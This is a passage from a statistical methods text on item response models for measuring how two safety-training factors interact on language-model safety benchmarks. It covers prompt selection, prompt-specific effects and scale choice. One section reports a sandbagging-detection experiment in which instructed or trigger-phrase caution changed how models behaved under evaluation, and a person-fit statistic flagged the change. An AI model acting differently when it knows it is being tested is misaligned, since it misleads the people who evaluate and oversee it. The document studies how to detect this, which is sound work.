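The second comparison doesn't apply to an interaction, which depends on distances on the trait, not a forecast of the raw score. But it shows the risk of estimating the traits of very safe models with a prior taken from an ordinary set of models.

### Harder prompts

The way to get more information is to use prompts that the models sometimes fail. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, the information from a 2PL prompt peaks at a²/4, where θ equals the difficulty. How quickly it falls away from that point depends on the discrimination:

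| Distance between θ and b | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Doubling a prompt's discrimination quadruples the information it provides if the prompt is well matched to the model, but reduces that information if the prompt is three units too easy. A set of highly discriminating prompts can therefore measure ordinary chat models very well but provide almost no information about a model with two successful safety interventions.

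Experimenters can choose the prompts in advance if they have rough estimates of the four traits. In the running example, 200 prompts of difficulty 2, the midpoint, give a standard error of 0.37 for the interaction. Using 50 prompts at difficulty 0, 100 at 2 and 50 at 4 gives the same standard error and depends less on guessing the midpoint correctly.

Adaptive testing chooses prompts for each model based on its replies so far, so it suits models at different stages of training. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* reports that the most informative questions were very easy early in pretraining and very difficult at the end.

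If an adaptive test could give every model in the running example 200 prompts exactly at its own level, the error in the interaction would fall from 0.37 to 0.28. But the result would depend more on the calibration. In an adaptive test, mostly the model with both factors would answer the hardest prompts. If the calibration overstated the difficulty of those prompts by 0.3, that model's trait estimate would be about 0.3 too high, creating a false interaction of +0.3. If all four models answered only those prompts, the same error would raise all four estimates equally and cancel out.

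Adaptive selection also can't make up for a lack of hard prompts in the benchmark. If the hardest prompt is three units below a model's trait, even the best available prompt gives little information about that trait.

### Adaptive and random selection compared

The evidence on adaptive testing concerns how well a short test reproduces a full benchmark, and no study seems to have measured its effect on an interaction. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated on some of their models and tested ten others, averaging over 70 to 100 random splits. The table compares adaptive selection with raw rates on the same number of random prompts. The figures are rank correlations with the full-benchmark order:

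| Benchmark | Prompts per model | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection clearly helped on the first three benchmarks. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection was better with 19 prompts (0.71, against 0.46 for random prompts), but random prompts reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, and adaptive selection still hadn't reached 0.90 with 3,000.

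The SafetyBench result probably comes from calibrating 11,435 items on only 19 models. Trait estimates from the same item parameters also reached 0.97 when the prompts were chosen at random, so the parameters were adequate for scoring. But adaptive selection picks the items with the highest estimated discriminations, and with so few models, many of those estimates are probably too high.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the relative spread of the discriminations to predict where adaptive selection will help, since a wide spread means a few prompts provide most of the information. They acknowledge two exceptions among their six benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests has the narrowest spread but benefited greatly from adaptive selection, and HarmBench has a moderate spread but showed no benefit.

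Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had more models for calibration and measured errors in the predicted full score instead of rankings, did find that adaptive selection helped on HarmBench. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, errors were 18 to 34% lower with ten adaptive prompts than with ten random ones. With 25 prompts, they were 4 to 21% lower, and with 50, random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for the average of all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed, where it took about 55 random prompts to match 25 adaptive ones.

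Research on capability benchmarks also supports choosing prompts at random once the sample is reasonably large. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that ranking models of similar accuracy consistently often takes as many as 250 examples, and that random sampling is competitive at that size. A factorial experiment usually compares similar models too, so ten prompts are unlikely to be enough, however they are chosen.

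One study is closer to a training experiment because it followed a single system as it changed. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used 574 evaluation runs of a data-analysis agent on a benchmark of 519 questions, calibrating on the first half of the runs and testing on the second. These are their average errors in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

| Questions used | Random | Adaptive, Rasch model | Adaptive, several traits |
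|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With 100 questions, adaptive testing was no better than random sampling under the Rasch model but much better under a 2PL model with several traits. The choice of response model therefore mattered more than adaptivity. She and Lin nevertheless deployed a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because it was easier to operate. Its error with 100 questions was 2.65 points.

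A fixed set has another advantage for interactions. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, studied random subsets of 70 benchmarks and found that most reproduce the full scores well but a few are far off. A major source of the large errors is a shift common to all models, which occurs when a subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. This shift is a serious problem for reporting scores, but in a factorial experiment where every model answers the same subset, it cancels out of the interaction if it is equal for all four cells.

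Adaptive and fixed selection both depend on earlier results, which may not cover the models of interest. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that no selection method consistently beat the average of a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the calibration models. The model with both safety factors could be in that position. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that calibrated items may not exist for a new benchmark or a safety-critical task.

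Without a calibrated set, a pilot run can show which prompts are too easy. The experimenter should choose prompts by their average difficulty across all four cells rather than by whether the model with both factors failed them. Some of those failures would come from quirks of that model's training, and a test built from those prompts would make the combination of factors look worse than it is.

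## When training changes some prompts more than others

The interaction estimates described so far assume that a training factor changes a model's trait θ but not any prompt's difficulty or discrimination. Under this assumption, if factor A adds 2 logits on requests for bomb recipes, it must also add 2 logits on requests for phishing emails that have the same discrimination. But training data often covers a narrower range of requests. Training on refusals about weapons may greatly change a model's replies to weapons requests but hardly change its replies to phishing requests, and a single shift in θ can't describe both changes.

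Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, state this assumption for experiments in general: the treatment affects the measurements only through the latent outcome. In their example, an outcome is recorded in miles for the control group and in kilometres for the treated group, so a difference between the averages could mislead.

### Differential item functioning and prompt-specific effects

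A prompt shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if models from two groups have different chances of replying safely to it even when they have the same θ. An overall difference between the groups is not DIF. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models averaged 0.507, but no prompt showed significant DIF between the two groups once the models were matched on θ.

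DIF is *uniform* if the difference in logits is the same at every θ, which is equivalent to a shift in the prompt's difficulty. If the discrimination changes, the DIF is nonuniform. Discriminations may be less stable than difficulties. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted separate item response models to translations of the same questions, using about 100 language models. For mathematics questions in 11 languages, agreement on the order of the items (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.53 for the 2PL difficulties and 0.19 for the discriminations. Within a single language, estimates from two halves of the models agreed well, so noise is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Parameters estimated before training may also fail to hold after it, although training changes the respondent rather than the prompt.

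In a training experiment the groups are the cells. The explanatory item response model can include uniform DIF by giving each prompt j its own response to each factor:

logit P(safe) = aⱼ(θ − bⱼ + δᴬⱼA + δᴮⱼB + δᴬᴮⱼAB)

As before, α and β are the factors' general effects on θ, and γ is their interaction. A positive δᴬⱼ means factor A helps more on prompt j than α predicts. The new term δᴬᴮⱼ lets the interaction vary between prompts. Setting every δ to zero gives the earlier model.

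The replies can't determine γ and the δs without a further rule, because adding a constant to γ and subtracting it from every δᴬᴮⱼ leaves all the probabilities the same. One rule is to make the δs sum to zero across prompts, which makes γ the average interaction on the benchmark. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, use a similar rule across groups, requiring the effects of different model families on an item to sum to zero. Another rule is to assume that the δs of some chosen anchor prompts are zero. For anchors, Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages.

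The two rules can give different values of γ. Suppose A and B reinforce each other by 3 logits on a third of the prompts and don't interact on the rest. The sum-to-zero rule gives a γ of 1, while anchoring on the unaffected prompts gives a γ of 0 and DIF on a third of the prompts. Both results fit the replies equally well, so anyone reporting γ has to state which rule they used.

### A false interaction on the latent scale

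Leaving out the δs can do more damage than blurring the average. Suppose every prompt has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, and the baseline model is at θ = 0, so its logit is −2 on every prompt. Factors A and B each add 4 logits, but only on one half of the prompts. Their effects add exactly on every prompt, so no prompt has an interaction.

If both factors act on the same half, the safe rates are:

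| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected half | 11.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Other half | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| All prompts | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| θ from a single-trait fit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.23 |

Because all the prompts have the same difficulty, the fitted θ is 2 plus the logit of the overall rate. The interaction is 2.23 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.77 logits, so the factors look almost completely redundant.

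If the factors act on different halves, the picture changes:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's half | 11.9% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| B's half | 11.9% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| All prompts | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| θ from a single-trait fit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The estimated interaction is now zero. The two cases differ only in whether the factors cover the same prompts. Whether they do may be useful to know when choosing training data, but it is not an interaction on any prompt.

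In the first case, the affected half of the prompts has reached its ceiling, but the overall rate of 55.8% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. The single-trait model corrects for a ceiling only through θ and the prompts' difficulties, neither of which indicates that half the prompts are at their ceiling and the other half are unaffected by training.

The result also depends on how hard the prompts are. Keeping everything else the same and changing the common difficulty gives these apparent interactions:

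| Difficulty of all prompts | Same half, raw rate | Same half, θ | Different halves, raw rate | Different halves, θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 points | −1.00 | 0 | +1.90 |
| 2 | −32 points | −1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.90 | 0 | −1.90 |

The zero on the latent scale at difficulty 2 is therefore a coincidence, caused by the rates lying symmetrically around 50%. In three of the six cases, neither the raw rates nor any single prompt has an interaction, but the latent scale shows one of 1.90 logits, so a developer who switched to θ to remove a false interaction would have created one.

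The model with prompt-specific effects gets this right. In the first case, the logits in the four cells are −2, 2, 2 and 6 on the affected half of the prompts and −2 throughout on the other half. Each factor has an average effect of 2, with δ = +2 on the affected half and −2 on the other, and γ is zero.

### Treatment effects on single items

Education researchers and epidemiologists have studied the same problem in trials with people. Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023), in *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, use the term *item-level heterogeneous treatment effect* for a treatment effect that differs between test questions. Such effects seem to be common. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, analysed data from economics, education and health research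 and found that average effects had masked variation between items.

The most detailed example concerns antidepressants. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) pooled six-week scores on a 17-item depression scale for 5,313 patients from 24 placebo-controlled trials of SSRIs. Their model lets the treatment effect on each item differ from the average effect, and they note that these differences are equivalent to uniform DIF caused by the treatment.

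On average the drugs lowered the logit of a worse rating by 0.20, but the effects on individual items had a standard deviation of 0.18. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on a similar new item ran from −0.58 (a large benefit) to +0.17 (a moderate harm). Six items that form an established subscale for the severity of depression showed much larger effects than the other 11, and this difference explained about half of the variation.

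Some of the reasons are specific to the drugs. SSRIs can cause insomnia and loss of appetite, which count as symptoms of depression on the scale, so a patient's mood might improve while those items get worse. A training factor can likewise affect scores in ways unrelated to the trait, for example by changing the wording of refusals so that a judge that searches for certain phrases misses them.

Allowing for item-level effects almost doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052. The increase comes from the choice of items, which adds an error of s/√J when item effects have a standard deviation of s and the scale has J items. Here that error is 0.18/√17 = 0.044, and the combined standard error is √(0.027² + 0.044²) = 0.052. The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about depression in general, because the smaller one applies only to these 17 items.

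A safety benchmark has many more items, but they may not reduce this error much, because training effects are more likely to vary by topic than by individual prompt. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 logit. If it varied between 400 unrelated prompts, it would add an error of only 0.05 logits. If it varied between seven equally large harm categories instead, the error would be 1/√7, or 0.38 logits, however many prompts each category had.

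### False interactions with the baseline level

Researchers often test whether a treatment works better for people who start from a lower level. In *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2025) explain that education studies commonly look for an interaction between the treatment and a characteristic that pupils had beforehand. Such an interaction can arise because the treatment works differently for different pupils, or because it has a larger effect on easy questions than on hard ones. Gilbert and colleagues show analytically and by simulation that total scores can't distinguish the two. In a trial of a second-grade reading intervention, they found that any apparent interaction with pupils' earlier ability came from the link between how large the effect was on a question and how easy that question was.

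The same thing can happen with two training factors, because factor B changes the level from which factor A starts. Suppose half the prompts have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4, and the baseline is at θ = 0. B adds 4 logits on every prompt, while A adds 2 logits on only one kind of prompt. No prompt has an interaction. The estimated effects of A on θ are:

| Prompts that A changes | Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Apparent interaction |
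|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ones (difficulty 0) | 1.52 | 0.06 | −1.5 |
| Hard ones (difficulty 4) | 0.38 | 1.86 | +1.5 |

With B present, the model being tested already gives safe replies to 98% of the easy prompts, so if A helps only on those, it can improve almost nothing. The single-trait model accounts for the small gain on the easy prompts but also predicts a large gain on the hard ones. When that gain doesn't appear, the fitted result wrongly suggests that A has stopped working. If A changes only the hard prompts, the error goes the other way.

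Blunt requests are usually easy and disguised ones hard, so a dataset of blunt requests would have the pattern in the first row. Even a dataset that doesn't appear to favour any topic could therefore cause this error.

The antidepressant study tested the mechanism in simulations with no true interaction between treatment and baseline level. When the item-level effects were strongly correlated, positively or negatively, with how commonly patients reported the symptom, a model with a constant treatment effect produced a spurious interaction with substantial bias. Modeling the item-level effects and their correlation removed the bias. In the real trials, the correlation was about −0.5, but modeling it only moved the estimated interaction with baseline depression from −0.015 to −0.024, and neither estimate was significant. A correlation is therefore a reason to check whether an estimated interaction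 is biased, but is not enough to dismiss it.

### Models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed both a general and a selective shift in language models in an experiment designed to detect *sandbagging*, where a model behaves differently in a test than it normally would. They used 196 direct requests from HarmBench and added a system prompt telling the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Depending on the condition, this instruction applied to every request, only to the harm category in which the model was weakest, or only to requests with a trigger phrase.

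When the instruction applied to every request, it raised θ by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. The selective instructions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. These smaller increases may reflect strong effects on a few prompts, which would look like weak general effects to someone who looked only at θ.

To find the selective changes, the researchers used a *person-fit statistic*, which measures how well a model's pattern of replies matches the pattern expected at its θ. They start from the log-likelihood of the replies,

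l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the score on prompt j and Pⱼ the chance of a safe reply at the estimated θ. The statistic then compares l with the values it would usually take for a model that follows the curves:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

A strongly negative l_z means that the model failed prompts it should have passed and passed prompts it should have failed. Suppose a benchmark has ten easy prompts at difficulty −2 and ten hard ones at difficulty 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Three models each give ten safe replies, so all three have an estimated θ of 0:

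| Safe replies, easy prompts | Safe replies, hard prompts | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | −5.3 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower. They chose this cutoff because 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below it, so the false-positive rate is 10% by design.

| Scope of the instruction | Runs that l_z flagged |
|---|---|
| Every request | 35% |
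| Weakest harm category | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |

The l_z statistic did not flag most of the general shifts, as expected if caution moved the models along the scale without changing the order of the prompts. A separate test, which compared θ from 40 prompts with the model's earlier θ, detected 84% of these shifts. However, l_z flagged 7 of 10 runs when the general instruction came with an incentive, compared with 4 of 21 for the other two wordings. An instruction to be cautious everywhere may still affect some requests more than others.

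The low rate for the other wordings is only weak evidence that the shift was even across prompts. A very cautious model gives few unsafe replies, so few replies could look out of place. The experiment also used instructions rather than training, and the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuned models might be harder to detect. The experiment does show that a narrow change in behaviour can leave θ almost unchanged, and that the individual replies can reveal the change.

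In a factorial experiment, l_z is more useful for comparing cells than for judging single runs. With 12 independent runs and a 10% false-positive rate, there is a 72% chance that at least one run will be flagged by accident. If l_z is clearly lower in all the runs with factor A than in the runs without it, A has probably changed some prompts more than others.

### Checks by prompt category

The person-fit statistic l_z can miss even an extreme selective change. In the earlier example where all prompts have difficulty 2 and both factors act on the same half, the model with both factors has an l_z of zero. All the prompts have the same predicted chance of a safe reply, so every pattern with the same number of safe replies is equally probable. The statistic can detect a selective change only if the affected prompts differ from the others in difficulty or discrimination.

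Comparing predicted and observed rates within each category reveals the misfit. The single-trait fit predicts 55.8% safe replies on both halves, but the observed rates are 99.8% and 11.9%. With 100 prompts in each half, the standard error is about 5 points, so both rates are almost nine standard errors from the prediction. The overall rates agree perfectly, as they must at the best fit. Every cell needs this check because, when the factors act on different halves, the misfit appears only in the models with one factor and not in the model with both.

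The researcher has to choose the categories, preferably before seeing the results. HarmBench divides its prompts both by type of request (direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) and into seven harm domains. A division based on the content of the training data may work better, such as one between topics that factor A covers and topics it doesn't.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether such categories can account for DIF between developers. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models using the *Mantel-Haenszel* method, which sorts models into bands of similar θ and compares the groups' odds of a safe reply within each band. If 6 of 8 models from one group and 1 of 4 from the other pass a prompt in one band, the odds are 3 and 1/3, and the odds ratio is 9. The method then pools these comparisons across bands. To set the cutoff, they simulated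 5,000 tables without DIF.

When Stewart and colleagues estimated a single θ for all of HarmBench, 13 prompts showed DIF. That fell to 1 with a separate θ for each of the three types of request, and to 2, both about cybercrime, with a separate θ for each of the seven harm domains. Most of the DIF may therefore have come from combining different kinds of prompt in one score. They caution that this doesn't rule out real differences between developers in particular domains, because the separate domain θs can capture those differences, which then don't appear as DIF.

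That absorption is helpful in a training experiment. If factor A moves all the copyright prompts by the same amount, the shift appears as an effect of A on a separate θ for copyright, and the problem does not affect the interaction within that category. The Mantel-Haenszel method is less suitable because training moves the cells apart. Models at θ = 0 and θ = 4 will rarely fall into the same band, so there may be nothing to compare.

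Deleting prompts because they show DIF can remove the effect under study. If a factor teaches a model to refuse requests about weapons, the weapons prompts will show DIF because the training worked. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes a similar problem in American school tests. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test was designed to cover, rather than to irrelevant content that should be removed.

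Deleting prompts can also change close comparisons. Zheng and Yang rescored language models on five capability benchmarks, using only the half of the items with the least DIF between model families. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with typically 11 to 25% on random subsets of the same size. On the fifth, swaps were no more common than on random subsets. An interaction is also a small difference between larger numbers, so it could be just as sensitive to the choice of prompts.

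It is better to keep all the prompts and estimate the interaction separately in each category. Fu and Green similarly recommend analysing the treatment's effect on each measure separately when a latent-outcome model doesn't fit. These separate estimates are less precise because each uses fewer prompts. In HarmBench's smallest domain, which has 22 prompts, the standard error of the interaction would be at least 0.85 logits with one run per cell and discriminations of 1, even if every prompt were ideally matched to every model and training runs didn't vary. Two or three broad categories are therefore more practical than seven narrow ones, and a hierarchical model can pool the estimates to the extent that they are similar across categories.

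If the interaction is near zero in every category but the overall estimate is clearly negative, that would point to the same-half problem. If one category has a large interaction and the others have none, the overall γ is an average that describes none of them, and the developer should report the estimate for each category instead. Neither check can detect a difference between prompts that recurs within each category, such as a factor that affects blunt requests more than disguised ones in every harm domain. Dividing the prompts a second time, by difficulty, would test for that.

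## Whether the latent scale has equal units, and when the probability scale is the right one

An interaction on the latent scale is a comparison of distances. In the running example, factor A moves a model from 0 to 2 without B and from 2 to 4 with B, and the interaction is zero only if those two steps are the same amount of change. Comparing the steps requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same amount everywhere. If θ only ranked the models, an interaction in θ could be removable, just like one in raw rates.

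### Three scales that fit the same replies

Take a Rasch model and replace each trait and each difficulty by its exponential, T = e^θ and D = e^b. The chance of a safe reply becomes

P(safe) = T / (T + D)

A model at θ = 2 given a prompt of difficulty −1 now has T = 7.39 and D = 0.37, so its chance of a safe reply is 7.39/7.76, or 95.3%, as before. The probabilities are unchanged for every model and prompt, so the new version fits any table of replies as well as the old one.

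T is the odds of a safe reply to a prompt of difficulty 0, or the number of safe replies per unsafe one. A researcher could equally well count unsafe replies per safe one, with a minus sign so that higher still means safer. The running example then has three interactions:

| Scale | Neither factor | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe replies per unsafe reply, e^θ | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 54.6 | +40.8 |
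| Minus unsafe replies per safe reply, −e^(−θ) | −1 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.75 |

More replies can't show which row is right, because all three rows give every reply the same probability. The rows differ only in what counts as "no interaction". With no interaction on the exponential scale, the fourth model would be at 7.4 + 7.4 − 1 = 13.8, which is a θ of 2.6 rather than 4.

Some uses of an item response model do not depend on which of the three scales is chosen. For example, forecasting how often a given model would reply safely to a different mix of prompts requires only the probabilities.

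### What the logistic curve fixes and what it assumes

If a researcher requires the formula σ(a(θ − b)) to hold for every prompt, they can still shift θ or change its unit, but they can't transform it nonlinearly. The logistic curve produces an interval scale in that sense, but only because the researcher chose to require that formula.

Whether the latent scale has equal units is partly testable. With a single prompt, any rising curve can be made logistic by stretching θ in the right places, so the curve's shape depends only on how the scale is defined. With 400 prompts, the same stretching has to make all 400 curves logistic, and real data can fail that test. If the data pass, there is a scale on which the curves have a simple shape, but equal distances on that scale need not be equal changes in a model's caution.

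Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, showed why a researcher might prefer another scale. In all six of his data sets, the harder items also had higher discriminations. He considered this relationship unpleasant and removed it by transforming the ability scale.

Such a change can create an interaction where there was none. Suppose, as an invented example, that discrimination doubles with every 2 units of difficulty, so that prompts at difficulties −2, 0 and 2 have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Stretching the scale at each point in proportion to the discrimination there makes all the prompts equally steep at their own difficulty. It also moves the four models from 0, 2, 2 and 4 to 0, 2.9, 2.9 and 8.7, which changes the interaction from 0 to +2.9. The probabilities are the same on both scales, so the choice depends on whether it matters more to have exactly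 logistic curves, as on the original scale, or discriminations unrelated to difficulty, as on the new one.

### The argument from conjoint measurement

Rasch's followers think there is a better reason than simplicity. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) starts from physical measurement. Two lumps of clay joined together weigh the sum of their separate weights, which gives weight a unit that anyone can check. Psychological traits don't combine like that, and neither does a model's caution. Psychologists used to conclude from this that they could only rank people on a trait.

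The theory of *additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and Tukey axiomatized in 1964, gives conditions under which a latent scale has equal units. It applies to a table in which each cell depends on both its row and its column, here the language model and the prompt. If some order-preserving rescaling turns every cell into the sum of a row value and a column value, and some technical conditions also hold, then the row and column values are on an interval scale with a common unit. Whether such a rescaling exists is the question of whether an interaction is removable, applied to models and prompts instead of two training factors.

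In the Rasch model, the logit rescales the probability of a safe response into a sum of a model's value and a prompt's value, because logit P(safe) = θ − b. In the 2PL with unequal discriminations, the logit is a(θ − b), which is not such a sum.

This is the best argument for the latent scale in a training experiment. The table of models and prompts sets the units before anyone looks at the training factors, so a researcher can't choose whichever rescaling makes A and B look independent. But the argument doesn't rule out the exponential version of the scale, in which the chance of a safe reply depends on the ratio T/D. A table that is a sum in logits is a product in odds, so conjoint measurement gives equal units only after the researcher has decided to treat the combination as a sum.

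Perline and colleagues also tested the idea on data from the United States Board of Parole, which cover nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released convicts, such as whether they had ever had parole revoked. They scaled the data with the Rasch model and with a program that searches for the order-preserving rescaling closest to a sum. The two methods' estimates correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items.

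This is less impressive than it looks, because the estimates for people consist of one value for each total score from 1 to 8, and any two smoothly rising sequences of eight numbers correlate highly. For example, on a test of nine equally hard items, the raw scores from 1 to 8 correlate at 0.995 with the logits of those scores divided by nine. The fit looked good overall, but for six of the nine items the difficulty differed between people with low and high total scores, which the Rasch model rules out.

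### Discarding prompts to save the scale

Rasch advocates would change the items in response to such a misfit. Wright (1988), in *How Interaction Denies Objectivity*, imagines boys who gain 40 points from book X and 20 from book Y, and girls who gain 20 from X and 40 from Y, so nobody can say which book is better. He argues that giving each question its own discrimination allows the same kind of interaction between test-takers and questions, and that researchers should construct their data to prevent it. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) likewise holds that if the answers to a new physics test don't fit the Rasch model, the test should be revised rather than the model.

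*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It uses a Rasch model to place comments, rating questions and raters on one logit scale, and describes the scale's invariance as mathematically guaranteed. Invariance means that the scale works the same way whichever raters, objects and questions a study uses.

The mathematics guarantees this only for data that fit the model, and safety prompts probably differ in discrimination. A developer could keep only prompts with similar discriminations, but would then be measuring the interaction on a narrower benchmark, which might exclude the prompts where training has the most effect. Wright's rule must also apply only to prompts, because a crossover between training factors, of the kind in his example, is a result the experiment is meant to detect.

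### Michell's objection and the Rasch paradox

The psychologist Joel Michell rejects the whole procedure. In *Is psychometrics pathological science* (2008), he argues that psychometrics rests on the premise that psychological attributes are quantities, and that psychometricians rarely question this premise. Axioms for quantity were available from 1901, three years before the paper he treats as the field's beginning. In a reply to critics, *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), he goes further and sketches an argument that the attributes tests assess have a feature logically incompatible with being quantities.

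Defenders answer that researchers routinely test item response models against data, and that a model such as Rasch's could fail those tests. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) takes the middle position that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce conjoint measurement but could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an empirical relation between the things measured.

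Michell's most useful point for language models is the *Rasch paradox*. *IRT Measurement Models for Conjoint Analysis* explains that removing sources of error normally makes an observation more precise, but would make measurement under the Rasch model much less precise. Suppose models replied without randomness, and each passed every prompt below its level and failed every prompt above it. We could then recover the order of the models and prompts from the table, but not the distances between them. The distances in a fitted Rasch model come from exceptions to this pattern, where a careless model passes a hard prompt or a cautious model fails an easy one.

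One logit is therefore a unit of inconsistency. At temperature zero, much of this inconsistency consists of stable quirks of particular models on particular prompts, and a training factor could change the number of quirks. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes the general problem. A logistic model assumes the same amount of unexplained variation in every group, and if the amounts differ, the model can show an interaction even when the treatment has the same underlying effect on each group.

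Suppose the four models are at 0, 2, 2 and 4, and that B also halves the unsystematic variation. On prompts of difficulty 0, the logits are 0 with neither factor, 2 with A, 4 with B and 8 with both, so the interaction appears to be +2 when it is really 0. Unlike the choice between θ and e^θ, this error can be detected in the data, because prompts at −2 and 2 are 4 logits apart for models without B and 8 logits apart for models with it. Von Hippel and Schuetze recommend software that lets the variation differ between groups. The equivalent in a 2PL is to let all the discriminations change by a common factor in the cells with B.

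### Uneven units in a simulation and in school data

Domingue and colleagues, whose simulations showed how often linear models find false interactions near ceilings and floors, say that estimates from latent variable models need not have equal units any more than total scores do. They tested the consequences with two effects of 1, no interaction and normally distributed noise. They then replaced each outcome y* with

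y = 1.05^(y*/k)

This is called Lord's transformation. It stretches the upper end of the scale and compresses the lower end, and a smaller k makes both effects stronger. Linear regression on the transformed outcome produced false interactions, and the bias and false positive rate grew as k got smaller. Domingue and colleagues offer no corrected analysis for comparison, because in practice nobody knows which function has distorted the scale.

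Slightly uneven units create only a slight false interaction, as the same formula shows for the running example. With k = 1, the effect of A would look 10% larger with B than without it. It would look 22% larger with k = 0.5 and 2.7 times as large with k = 0.1. At k = 0.049 the transformation is the exponential scale, where the effect is more than seven times as large with B as without it.

A report could therefore include a sensitivity check showing how uneven the units would have to be for the interaction to vanish. If the four estimates were 0, 2, 2 and 5, the interaction would be +1. It would vanish only if a unit of θ between 2 and 5 represented two thirds as much of the trait as a unit between 0 and 2. Readers can then judge whether such unevenness is plausible.

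Domingue and colleagues see no general way to detect or correct uneven units. They suggest considering models that treat the outcome as merely ordered, and say that a single study should rarely count as decisive evidence of an interaction. An ordered logistic regression makes the spacing of a judge's grades from 1 to 5 irrelevant, but its interaction coefficient is still on a logistic latent scale, whose units may also be uneven.

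The choice of scale has reversed a finding in education research. Von Hippel and Schuetze report a study that followed children's reading and scored the same tests in two ways. Children in poverty fell further behind during first grade when scored by the number of correct answers, but caught up when scored by ability estimated from an item response model. Different item response scales have also given inconsistent answers to this question, so preferring item response scales on principle would not settle it.

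### What order alone can test

Conjoint measurement makes predictions that can be tested without units. One is independence, which means that if a model is safer than another on one prompt, it must not be less safe on any other, and that prompts must keep their order across models. The other is double cancellation, which is tested on three rows and three columns at a time. Loftus used this test to identify interactions that no rescaling can remove. A 3 × 3 table allows one such test, a 4 × 4 table allows 16 and a 10 × 10 table allows 14,400, though some selections of rows and columns lack the order the test requires. Perline and colleagues point out that a table can pass every test of both kinds and still not be additive.

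A 2 × 2 experiment has no third row or column, so it can test only independence, which only a crossover violates. Four rates ordered as in the running example are therefore compatible with any conclusion about the interaction in θ, no matter how many prompts were used to estimate them.

The table of models and prompts is much larger, but its cells contain single replies rather than probabilities. Perline and colleagues estimated probabilities by grouping people with the same total score, and acknowledged that this is justified only if the Rasch model holds. Noise in these estimates can also obscure their order. The share of convicts who planned to live with a spouse or children fell from 18% among those with a total score of 4 to 13% among those with 5. This drop violates independence, but it is smaller than its standard error because each group had just over 80 people.

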